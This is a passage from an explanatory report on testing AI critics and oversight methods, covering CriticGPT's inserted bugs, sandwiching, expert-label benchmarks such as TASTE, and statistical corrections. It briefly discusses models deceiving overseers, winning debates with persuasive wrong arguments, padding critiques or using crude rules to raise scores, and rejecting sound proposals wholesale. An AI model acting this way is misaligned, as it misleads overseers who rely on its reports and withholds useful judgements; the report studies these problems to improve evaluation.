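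Errors in the answer key lower measured sensitivity more when flaws are rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed and the key is wrong on 5% of both the flawed and the sound answers, it marks 140 as flawed, 45 of them wrongly. An assistant that is 97% accurate on both kinds flags about 94 of those 140, so its measured sensitivity is 67% instead of 97%.

Evaluators can make an answer key less reliable by selecting questions that a good model seems to get wrong. In the 5% example, the key would be wrong on most of the questions they selected. Adversarial MedQA began with 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which the researchers chose because GPT-4's answer differed from the official one. Clinicians who could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question matched the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official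 answer.

*FindTheFlaws* excludes those 97 from its results as unreliable. The official answer or both clinicians may have been wrong, or doctors trained in Britain may follow different rules from those in the American exam. The clinicians had also read GPT-4's answer, which could have influenced them. One clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the early questions but on 58% of the later ones, after the researchers had warned that GPT-4 did poorly on this set. The other clinicians' agreement with GPT-4 did not change.

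### From known answers to unknown ones

An evaluator who shows that an assistant helps on questions with known answers still has to argue that it will help on questions whose answers nobody knows. No experiment can test this directly, because scoring the results would require knowing the answers.

The two kinds of question differ in ways that could matter. Questions have reliable answer keys because somebody was able to settle them, often with evidence that is easy to quote or calculate. Bowman and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so models have had practice at them. Other judgements rest on patterns that are hard to put into words. *FindTheFlaws* gives the example of a debate about which word is most likely to come next in a document. A model might predict the word accurately but be unable to explain why, so it would do better in the debate by choosing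 a word that is easier to defend. Training it to win debates could then make its answers worse, and a test based on quotations from a story would not reveal the problem.

Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model, who are becoming harder to find. In Adversarial MedQA, the best model named 80% of the flaws, while a single clinician named 34%. Evaluators can still use less capable models as assistants, but they have to assume the results will hold for stronger ones.

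The most relevant evidence is whether results carry over from one checkable task to another, and so far they often don't. Conversation length was related to accuracy on MMLU but not on QuALITY. People beat the model in the trial by Bowman and colleagues but not in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues. In *FindTheFlaws*, the ranking of o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 at naming flaws reversed between programming and scientific reasoning. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped both people and several AI judges, but they tested it on only one kind of question.

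A more demanding test would adopt Bowman and colleagues' goal for sandwiching, a method that works on the first attempt without expert feedback. Evaluators could develop a method in several fields, apply it once in a new field, and only then look at the answer key. They could also arrange the questions by difficulty and see how quickly the benefit shrinks as the questions get harder. If it does, notes on the actual flaws would help explain why. Judges may just find hard questions harder, or the assistants may be winning with bad arguments, in which case training them to persuade judges would make the problem worse.

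Even a method that passed such a test might fail with a model that was trying to deceive its overseers. Khan and colleagues note that training had inclined their debaters to be honest. Evaluators can tell a model to argue for a wrong answer, but a model trained to be truthful may do this badly. Overseers who detect its deception may still miss a more skilful one.

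## Testing with deliberately inserted errors

When nobody knows which of an AI system's answers are flawed, an evaluator can add a mistake to an answer and write down what it is. Raters then only have to decide whether a critique mentions that mistake, which is much easier than deciding whether the critique is good. For example, an evaluator could start with a secure version of the file-opening function and put in the "starts with" check. Ana, who believes that check is safe, could still score the critic correctly by comparing its comment with the evaluator's note.

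### How OpenAI tested CriticGPT

The best-known use of this method is OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, published in June 2024. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, a step they called tampering. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also gave them access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find.

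To compare the critics with people, the researchers had contractors write critiques without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

Raters then saw four critiques of the same program together, with a description of the known bug. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each critique. They rated whether each critique pointed out the described bug and how concise it was, and also answered the questions about missed issues, invented bugs and overall quality. The researchers looked mainly at which of two critiques got the higher rating, because people use a scale more consistently when comparing critiques of one program than across different programs.

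Raters agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the described bug than about anything else on the form. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall when the program had an inserted bug with a description than when it was an ordinary program an earlier rater had scored poorly. Without a description, raters must find the bugs themselves, check obscure claims and decide how much style should count, and they may differ on each.

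The second comparison changes both the programs and the information raters have, so it does not isolate the effect of the description. To do that, researchers would have to show the same tampered programs to some raters with the description and to others without it. Raters can also agree because the description leads them all to undervalue a critique that reports a different real bug.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

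On programs with inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, and both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge and some bugs were very hard to spot. They add that one could surely find people who would beat the models.

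The second test set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by accident and an earlier rater had caught.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% |
| Contractors helped by CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The paper's margin of two or three points either way is for a 69% confidence interval. The usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The 63% figure in OpenAI's public announcement is for the comparison with ChatGPT, not with people.

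CriticGPT's lead over people was smaller on natural bugs, at least partly because these bugs were easier for people to find, as someone had already caught every one of them. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may have given it an advantage on the first test set.

The contractors who had help started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT's own critiques. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by filtering CriticGPT's comments. They may have added little because they relied too heavily on CriticGPT, or because it had left them little to add.

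### Finding more bugs and inventing more bugs

A critic can raise its score on inserted bugs by making more comments. Suppose that each comment has a 25% chance of naming the inserted bug and a 20% chance of describing a bug that doesn't exist, independently of the other comments. A critique with two comments names the inserted bug 44% of the time and describes at least one nonexistent bug 36% of the time. With five comments, these figures rise to 76% and 67%. A test that counted only inserted bugs would rank a critic that makes five comments much higher than one that makes two, although its individual comments are no better.

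McAleese and colleagues saw this trade-off throughout their project and built a search method to control it. The method makes CriticGPT quote a passage from the program and comment on it, keeps the most promising of several drafts, and repeats the process to produce 28 candidate critiques. It then chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted human rating} + b \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

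Raising *b* produces longer critiques that find more real bugs but also contain more false claims. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between bugs found and false claims than the models alone did at any setting. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because testing this required a separate set of human ratings for each setting, which was too expensive.

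The right balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms depends on how people will use the critic. OpenAI's later code reviewer favours fewer false alarms, but Trębacz and colleagues argue that automated checks during training should instead catch as many potential mistakes as possible. Evaluators can compare critics fairly by allowing each the same number of comments, or by measuring how many real bugs each finds at the same rate of false alarms.

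### Problems in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, second raters who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

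The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% covers all the answers that people rated again, so the figures don't show that critiques helped people find four times as many problems. Out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, unaided raters would mark down about 60. If CriticGPT reported problems in 250 of them, contractors would confirm 24% of those, which is also 60. If it reported problems in 500, they would confirm 120, and if it reported problems in 100, only 24. Even when the totals are equal, the critic saves work, because people read 250 answers instead of 1,000.

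Some of the confirmed problems may also have been false, since a contractor may accept a convincing critique too easily. A clean comparison would have two groups review the same random sample of "flawless" answers, one with critiques and one without, and have someone else check the problems each group reported.

### When critiques did not help

McAleese and colleagues mostly assumed that people judge answers better when a critic finds more bugs. They tested this directly in only one setting, with mostly negative results. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, where one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors read a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critiques did not help significantly.

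The researchers suspect the critic had too little computing power for the task. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, but the critic had only one at each critique and could not spot the bugs. The researchers had also used an early critic without the search method.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies the same question with AI judges instead of people. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic helped the judge in only one of three model pairings on programming-contest problems, but in both pairings tested on abstract visual puzzles.

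The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish these conditions as a general rule, but the first would explain OpenAI's negative result, because a critic that cannot spot the bugs can do little to help a judge.

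### How inserted errors differ from natural ones

People who insert bugs usually change a small part of a program, whereas a model that makes its own mistake may have misunderstood the whole task. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on the same 127 programming tasks. A model trained to repair code by creating bugs and then fixing them repaired 63.7% of the programs with bugs inserted by people, but only 8.7% and 12.6% of the failed solutions written by two language models. The gap may be smaller for critics, because pointing out that a program takes the wrong approach is easier than rewriting it.

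Training on inserted errors can also lead a critic to report only the kinds of error that people insert. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search method, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, though the researchers attribute this to its greater caution and shorter training. A test that used only inserted bugs could easily miss such a weakness, because it would contain few errors of the types the critic had stopped reporting.

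Adding the missing types of error may not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to recognise errors inserted into worked multiplications and sudoku puzzles. In multiplication, the program that inserted errors could exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of Gemma 3's natural mistakes. Even so, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. The researchers think this is because natural mistakes depend on context, and a model tends to make them at the points in a calculation where it is least likely to notice them. A larger critic that reviews another model's work may do better.

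The mix of error types also affects the score. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether a model could find flaws inserted into chains of reasoning. The model caught every contradiction in all five attempts, but it caught only 42% of omissions in at least one attempt. If the inserted errors were split evenly between the two types, the model would catch 71% of them at least once. If 90% were omissions, it would catch 48%. An evaluator who doesn't know how common each type is in real answers should report a separate score for each type.

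### Errors inserted by models

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could insert errors closer to those that models naturally make. Using models is also cheaper than paying people. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to alter machine-learning papers so that each contained an error undermining one of its main claims. People who checked a sample judged 90% of Gemini's errors and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid. The rest mostly restated assumptions or limitations already in the paper.

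The final test contained 713 altered papers. Xi and colleagues limited each reviewer to ten short passages per paper, listed in order of importance, to stop it from highlighting everything. GPT-5 did best. Its first passage identified the inserted error in 9.0% of papers, and at least one of its ten did so in 39.1%.

These figures underestimate how many inserted errors GPT-5 can find, because the researchers discarded any error that a model could find in a fresh attempt after inserting it. GPT-5 found 53% of its own errors this way, and only the ones it had missed stayed in the test. The same problem affects the CriticGPT test, where contractors looked for bugs that a particular critic sometimes missed. Such filtering makes a test harder, but it also puts the model used as the filter at a disadvantage against other models. Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding from their ranking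 any result in which the same model had inserted the error and searched for it.

Detection rates also depend on which model inserts the errors. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had inserted and 30.9% of its own, and the other four reviewers also did worse on GPT-5's errors. GPT-5 may insert subtler errors, or it may be better at finding and discarding the easy ones.

Another approach is to let a model make mistakes by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 either to insert a bug into existing software or to add a new feature, and kept the result if it broke the software's tests. The accidental bugs were more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that in real projects. Claude Sonnet 4 later fixed 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and 41.4% of the accidental ones. Accidental bugs are less convenient for testing a critic, because a failed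 test shows that the code is wrong but not where, so someone still has to find and describe the flaw.

### Checking the test itself

An evaluator should first check whether the insertions leave clues unrelated to the errors. McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models had difficulty, which suggests that there were no obvious clues, though larger models did better. A detector that succeeds may have recognised the style of the edit or found the bug. To separate these explanations, the evaluator could ask the contractors who inserted the bugs to make harmless edits to other programs. If the detector flags those as well, it is recognising the edits.

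People can also try to spot the insertions. In *CORRECT* (2025), four experts tried to tell genuine failures from synthetic ones in records of multi-agent AI systems. They mistook 47.1% of the synthetic failures for genuine ones and recognised only 42.3% of the genuine ones, which is about as good as guessing. A critic trained on thousands of examples might still learn clues that people overlook, so the evaluator also needs a trained detector.

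The next check is to run the critic on a parallel set of natural errors. OpenAI's set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught, which favours bugs that are easy to see. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reduces this problem by combining 865 bugs that programmers caught during code review with others found only afterwards. Raters should judge natural and inserted errors in the same way. To validate *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a collection of gaps in descriptions of research ideas, people assessed 50 real gaps and 50 inserted ones without knowing which were which. If a new version of a critic improves on inserted errors but not on natural ones, it may have learned the style of the insertions.

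Finally, the evaluator needs untouched answers to measure false alarms. Inserted errors can be used to measure how often the critic catches known errors, but they don't show whether its other comments are right. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), language models often reject correct code. A test containing only flawed programs would not reveal this, and a model that rejected every program would get a perfect score for its verdicts.

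It also helps to run the critic on the original version of each program. If the critic gives the same vague warning about file paths for both versions, it probably hasn't detected the inserted bug.

Answers without inserted errors may still contain natural flaws. *SWR-Bench* (2025) uses code changes screened for known bugs and counts every comment on them as a false alarm, but acknowledges that the screening can miss some bugs. Undetected bugs could be much more common in unscreened software. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects and compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched one of those bugs. But a panel of AI models examined a sample of the unmatched findings and confirmed 84% as real bugs. One of the researchers also graded 180 findings by hand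 and agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases that both could decide. Someone therefore has to check each apparent false alarm before counting it.

Suppose an evaluator inserts one flaw into each of 100 answers and leaves another 100 untouched. The critic names 70 of the inserted flaws, so its sensitivity to them is 70%. It also flags 20 of the untouched answers, and a careful check shows that 8 of these contain real flaws. The other 12 are false alarms among at most 92 sound answers, so the false-alarm rate is at least 13%.

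At these rates, the critic's precision would be about 84% if half of all answers were flawed, as in the test, but only about 37% if a tenth were. The evaluator cannot learn the real prevalence of flaws from the test, because they chose how many to insert.

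## Building better reference labels from expert judgement

Some tasks have no answer key and no clear-cut errors that an evaluator could insert. Suppose an AI system advises a laboratory on which of two research proposals to fund. No program can check the advice, and seeing how the projects turn out would require funding both and waiting months. The evaluator has to ask experts, who may disagree almost as often as they agree.

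Unreliable ratings can hide real differences in quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. In a side experiment, researchers chose between human-written and AI-written proposals, and each kind won about half the time. The two kinds may have been equally good, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, and choosing at random would have produced the same results.

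For the main test, Baig and colleagues got better labels by having researchers rate proposals alone, discuss them in pairs and state how confident they were.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often simply because both give the same verdict most of the time. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

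Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. Kappa is 0 when the raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In the 1,000-answer example, two reviewers with the same error rates and independent mistakes agree on 86.7% of answers. Each flags 10.5% and passes 89.5%. By chance, both would flag 1.1% and both would pass 80.1%, so they would agree on 81.2%. Kappa is therefore (86.7 − 81.2) / (100 − 81.2), or 0.29. Most of their agreement comes from each reviewer passing nearly 90% of answers.

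When raters choose the better of two proposals, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 53% gives a kappa of 0.06, and agreement of 77% gives 0.54. Kappa doesn't reveal mistakes that raters share, because agreement on a wrong verdict raises kappa just as agreement on a correct one does.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. For one prompt, the model had to propose research that could help anticipate attacks that a safety system's evaluators had not designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each prompt.

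The four raters first worked alone. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher), and described their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong. The instructions encouraged them to mark two proposals as roughly equal if they had no real preference, and not to penalise details that would be easy to fix later, such as the choice of model. They had 90 minutes for five prompts, or about six minutes per proposal.

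The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements on the same five prompts, and each researcher gave revised ratings. Baig and colleagues could then test a researcher's ratings against those of the other pair, who served as held-out raters because they had not heard the discussion. Comparing the ratings with those of the researcher's own discussion partner would partly have measured how much the two had persuaded each other.

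Experts in other fields have worked in similar ways for decades. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an experiment with the Delphi method, in which experts make repeated estimates with feedback in between. TASTE's design is closest to IDEA, a recent relative of Delphi.

### What discussion and confidence added

For two proposals written for the same prompt, held-out researchers agreed with a researcher's preference at the following rates.

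| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and a filter that keeps only strongly confident judgements. Neither had much effect alone, with agreement at 49% for discussion only and 59% for the filter only. The combination may have worked because talking to a colleague taught the researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. Someone who hears a good objection may keep the same score but stop calling it a strong judgement.

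Luck may also have contributed to the 68% agreement, which comes from 58 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. One researcher supplied 30 of those comparisons. Baig and colleagues also checked whether discussion had merely averaged out two people's random errors. Averaging the partners' first scores instead gave 57% agreement, which suggests that the discussion itself helped, though this figure comes from only 44 comparisons.

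Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This raised agreement on same-prompt pairs from 68% to 83%, but left very few pairs. Of the 353 preferences researchers expressed after discussion, 65 were strong and only 19 also had a two-point gap. To get more pairs, they used the scores to compare proposals written for different prompts. Among these pairs, the two-point rule raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

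One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so each proposal was limited to ten appearances. The finished test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Each pair's label is one researcher's confident preference, and held-out researchers agreed with 77% of the labels.

That figure is noisy because, for many pairs, no single held-out researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead picked one held-out score at random for each proposal and checked which was higher, but one person's 3 may be another's 4. On the 50 pairs for which a held-out researcher had scored both, they report 83% agreement.

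### Why the researchers disagreed

Recordings of the discussions give some idea of what caused the remaining disagreement. Baig and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to summarise 129 disagreements and assign each a main cause, so the share for each cause is approximate.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
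| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposals answered the prompt | 5% |

Misreadings, confusing text and gaps in knowledge account for about a third of disagreements. A colleague can often clear these up in a minute, but without discussion an evaluator would record them as differences of opinion. Clearer instructions might remove another 5%.

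Different expectations and different weights account for 44% of the disagreements, and an hour's conversation will rarely settle these. In one case, two researchers ranked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. One favoured it because it was a simple first step, and the other thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other but kept their rankings.

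Disagreements about facts have a right answer, which later experiments might reveal. Evaluators can also reduce them by giving each expert proposals from their own narrow field, as Baig and colleagues recommend. Disagreements about how to weight criteria are harder to resolve, because well-informed experts may reasonably value novelty differently. Evaluators can set the weights in advance, for example by telling experts to ignore novelty, but the labels then measure quality only under those weights.

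### What a score of 60% means

Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 AI models that Baig and colleagues tested, chose the labelled proposal in 60% of pairs. To interpret this result, an evaluator needs to know what a perfect judge would score. A perfect judge would score below 100% because some labels are wrong. Its score could also differ from 77%, because when two researchers disagree, the held-out one may be mistaken.

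Suppose that each pair has a correct answer, that the labelling and held-out researchers are both right with probability *h*, and that their errors are independent. By the agreement formula, they agree at rate *A* = *h*² + (1 − *h*)², which gives

$$h = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{0.54}}{2} \approx 0.87$$

Each researcher is then right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would score 87%. The same formula converts the model's score into its true accuracy *a*:

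$$0.60 = 0.13 + 0.73\,a \quad\text{so}\quad a \approx 0.64$$

On these assumptions, the gap between researcher and model is about 23 points, not the 17 points that the raw scores suggest.

These assumptions are doubtful, however. The labels are probably more accurate than the held-out scores, because they come from confident researchers, while the scores come from researchers of any confidence. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, because all ten researchers came from the MATS fellowship or the Constellation research centre and may share mistaken opinions. The table shows how much each assumption matters, if the model's errors are independent of those in the labels.

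| Assumption, with agreement fixed at 77% | Score of a perfect judge | True accuracy of a model that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and held-out researchers equally accurate, errors independent | 87% | 64% |
| Held-out researchers right 80% of the time, errors independent | 95% | 61% |
| Labels always right | 100% | 60% |
| Held-out researchers always right | 77% | 69% |
| Equally accurate, but both wrong together on 10% of pairs | 79% | 68% |

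The ceiling could be anywhere from 77% to 100%, but the model's estimated accuracy stays between 60% and 69%. We can therefore be more confident that the model judges these pairs poorly than we can be about how well people judge them. If the model shares some of the researchers' errors, its true accuracy is lower than the table shows. Where a disagreement comes down to how much someone values novelty, there may be no correct answer, in which case "true accuracy" has no clear meaning.

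Sampling error is at least as large a problem. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the real margin is wider because the same proposals recur in many pairs. A model that guessed would nearly always score between about 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time.

The human agreement figure is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, and the figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped. When they removed the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remained. On these, human agreement was about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, but 52 pairs are too few to show that a gap of this size is real.

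Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest at 41%. A model that guesses will score below 50% about half the time, so only a score under roughly 40% would suggest that a model tends to prefer the worse proposal.

### Where the models went wrong

Part of the models' difficulty was in following instructions. The guidelines for the researchers ruled out judging how well a proposal answered its prompt, because all the proposals did so well enough. The models were given the same guidelines but often didn't follow this one. When both proposals in a pair answered the same prompt, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the prompts differed.

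When Fable 5 could see the prompts, it chose the labelled proposal in 69% of different-prompt pairs but only 31% of same-prompt pairs. Hiding the prompt raised the same-prompt scores of five leading models by 17 points on average. There are only 18 same-prompt pairs, but the pattern suggests that some of the shortfall came from models applying the wrong criterion, which is easier to fix than poor judgement.

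The wording of the task also mattered. In the main set-up, each model had to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% this way and 62% when Baig and colleagues asked for its own opinion, though most other models changed less or did worse. Some models' answers also depended on the order of the proposals. For the least consistent model, swapping them changed the stated probability that a given proposal was better by an average of 25 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore present every pair in both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, and average the results.

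Examples of the researchers' past ratings helped some models but not others. The models' justifications often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a given researcher seemed to like. A model could raise its score this way without learning to recognise good research.

### Objections to the labels

Because the filters kept only about one in nineteen preferences on same-prompt pairs, a high score on TASTE would be weak evidence that a model can make close calls. A low score is more informative, since a model that cannot pick the better proposal when an expert sees a clear difference is unlikely to do well when the difference is small. Close calls may matter less, because a laboratory loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two similar projects. But the filters probably removed some important cases too, where experts were unsure because the question was hard.

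Baig and colleagues selected pairs by the labelling researcher's own confidence and scores, without requiring anyone else to agree. Keeping only unanimous pairs would have guaranteed high agreement, so that agreement would have been no evidence of quality. Even four raters tossing coins would all agree on one item in eight. As a result of this selection method, TASTE contains 16 pairs on which most held-out scores contradict the label. Fable 5 reached only 64% on the 63 pairs where most held-out scores supported the label, so the disputed labels do not explain its low score.

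Discussion can also spread mistakes. If a persuasive researcher misunderstands a proposal, their partner may adopt the error, and their two revised ratings will look like independent support for it. This could explain why agreement among weak and medium judgements fell after discussion, but so could chance or changes in which judgements researchers called strong. Keeping pairs separate prevents an error in one pair from spreading to the other. Evaluators should also keep the first ratings, so they can see who changed their mind and ask why.

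A deeper objection is that raters can agree and still be wrong. If everyone in a research community overrates a fashionable method, held-out raters from that community will confirm the error. The labels in TASTE come from an even narrower group than its ten researchers suggest, because two of them supplied 65 of the 92 labels and four supplied none. A model with different but equally good taste would score badly. Recruiting raters from rival schools of thought would help. Statistical models that infer the truth from patterns of disagreement can't fully solve the problem, because they also have to assume something about the errors raters share.

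Where research produces measurable results, evaluators can score judgement by those results instead. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, had a separate coding agent run them, and interpreted the results, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn scored each model by how much compute its experiments needed to match the result of the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

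This looks very different from the near-chance scores on TASTE, but the two tests measure different skills. Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance and measured how efficiently a model made progress on it. TASTE measures judgement about which problem is worth working on, and that may depend on the risks of future AI systems that nobody can yet test.

Commenters on TASTE also objected that both the people and the models had too few resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which left little time to look up earlier work. The models could not search the web or discuss their answers. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved both when comparing proposals directly and when scoring them one at a time. So more reasoning alone would probably not have helped the others much, though better tools might have.

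The missing discussion affects the comparison with people more seriously. Before discussing the proposals, researchers with strong confidence and a two-point gap in their scores agreed with held-out researchers on just 59% of different-prompt pairs, about the same as the best model's overall score. The final test used different pairs, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the result supports the claim that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, not the broader claim that models judge research worse than people do.

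### Labels from conference reviews

Collecting new judgements is expensive, and 92 pairs are too few to rank models reliably. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets a much larger set by reusing reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its novelty and presentation. It starts with 35,209 submissions and keeps those whose reviewers were reasonably confident and gave similar soundness scores. It labels a paper sound if its average soundness score was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less, and drops the rest.

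They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results, and checked the extracts against the original text. The finished set contains 1,099 proposals, 458 of them unsound.

The labels do not quite match the task because the reviewers had read whole papers. Some may have given a low score because of weak results, which the extracted proposal does not show. A model that approved the proposal would then be marked wrong even if the plan was good. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone.

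Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, approved an average of 74.0% of the proposals that the reviews marked as unsound. They approved an average of 64.8% of those that the researchers themselves labelled unsound, so mismatched labels may have exaggerated the problem but don't fully explain it. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

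Ho and colleagues also told the models to treat a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Average of 12 models | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Accuracy, averaged over both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 26.0% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Strict instructions | 80.1% | 63.8% | 58% |

Under the strict instructions, the models rejected far more proposals, both sound and unsound, and were no better overall at telling them apart. An evaluator who looked only at the unsound proposals would therefore wrongly think that the instructions had tripled the models' ability to find flaws. Average accuracy across the two kinds of proposal rose from 63% to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 70% to 50% for GPT-5.4 because it rejected every proposal.

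A test of this size has much smaller sampling errors than TASTE, but it depends more heavily on consensus. Ho and colleagues selected papers whose reviewers gave similar scores, so the reviewers' agreement cannot also be evidence that the labels are right. The separate judgements of the 12 researchers are a more useful check.

### One careful rater

Almost all of the ratings in the dataset of rated conceptual arguments come from one person, Emery Cooper. A single rater applies one standard throughout, which avoids the noise that arises in TASTE when two people use the same five-point scale differently. One person can also spend longer on each item for the same money.

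The disadvantage is that an evaluator cannot tell a single rater's systematic errors from the truth. If Cooper undervalued a certain kind of argument, an assistant that did the same would score higher for it. Rating the critiques again after a few months would reveal random errors, but Cooper would probably repeat any systematic ones.

An evaluator who has ratings from only one expert can ask a second expert to rate a random sample of the items without seeing the first ratings. A sample of 100 items would give the rate of agreement between the two experts with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the experts also discuss the items on which they differ, as the researchers in TASTE did, the evaluator can learn how many of the differences came from misreadings and how many were real differences of opinion. The sample must be random, because checking only the clearest cases would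 make the labels look better than they are.

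## Correcting a score with measured human error rates

Expert labels like those in TASTE are too expensive to collect for thousands of answers, so evaluators often have to score an assistant against ordinary reviewers' labels. Evaluators can still estimate the assistant's true performance if they know how often the reviewers make each kind of mistake. They first give the reviewers a calibration set, a small group of answers with a trusted key, and count how many flaws the reviewers miss and how many sound answers they wrongly flag. The reviewers then label a much larger set that has no key, and the evaluators use the measured error rates to correct the assistant's score on that larger set.

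### Estimating how many answers are flawed

The correction comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and explained how to adjust it. With reviewers in place of the medical test, let *s* be their sensitivity, *f* their false-alarm rate and π the prevalence of flaws. They flag a share *s* of the flawed answers and a share *f* of the sound ones, so

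$$\text{share flagged} = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

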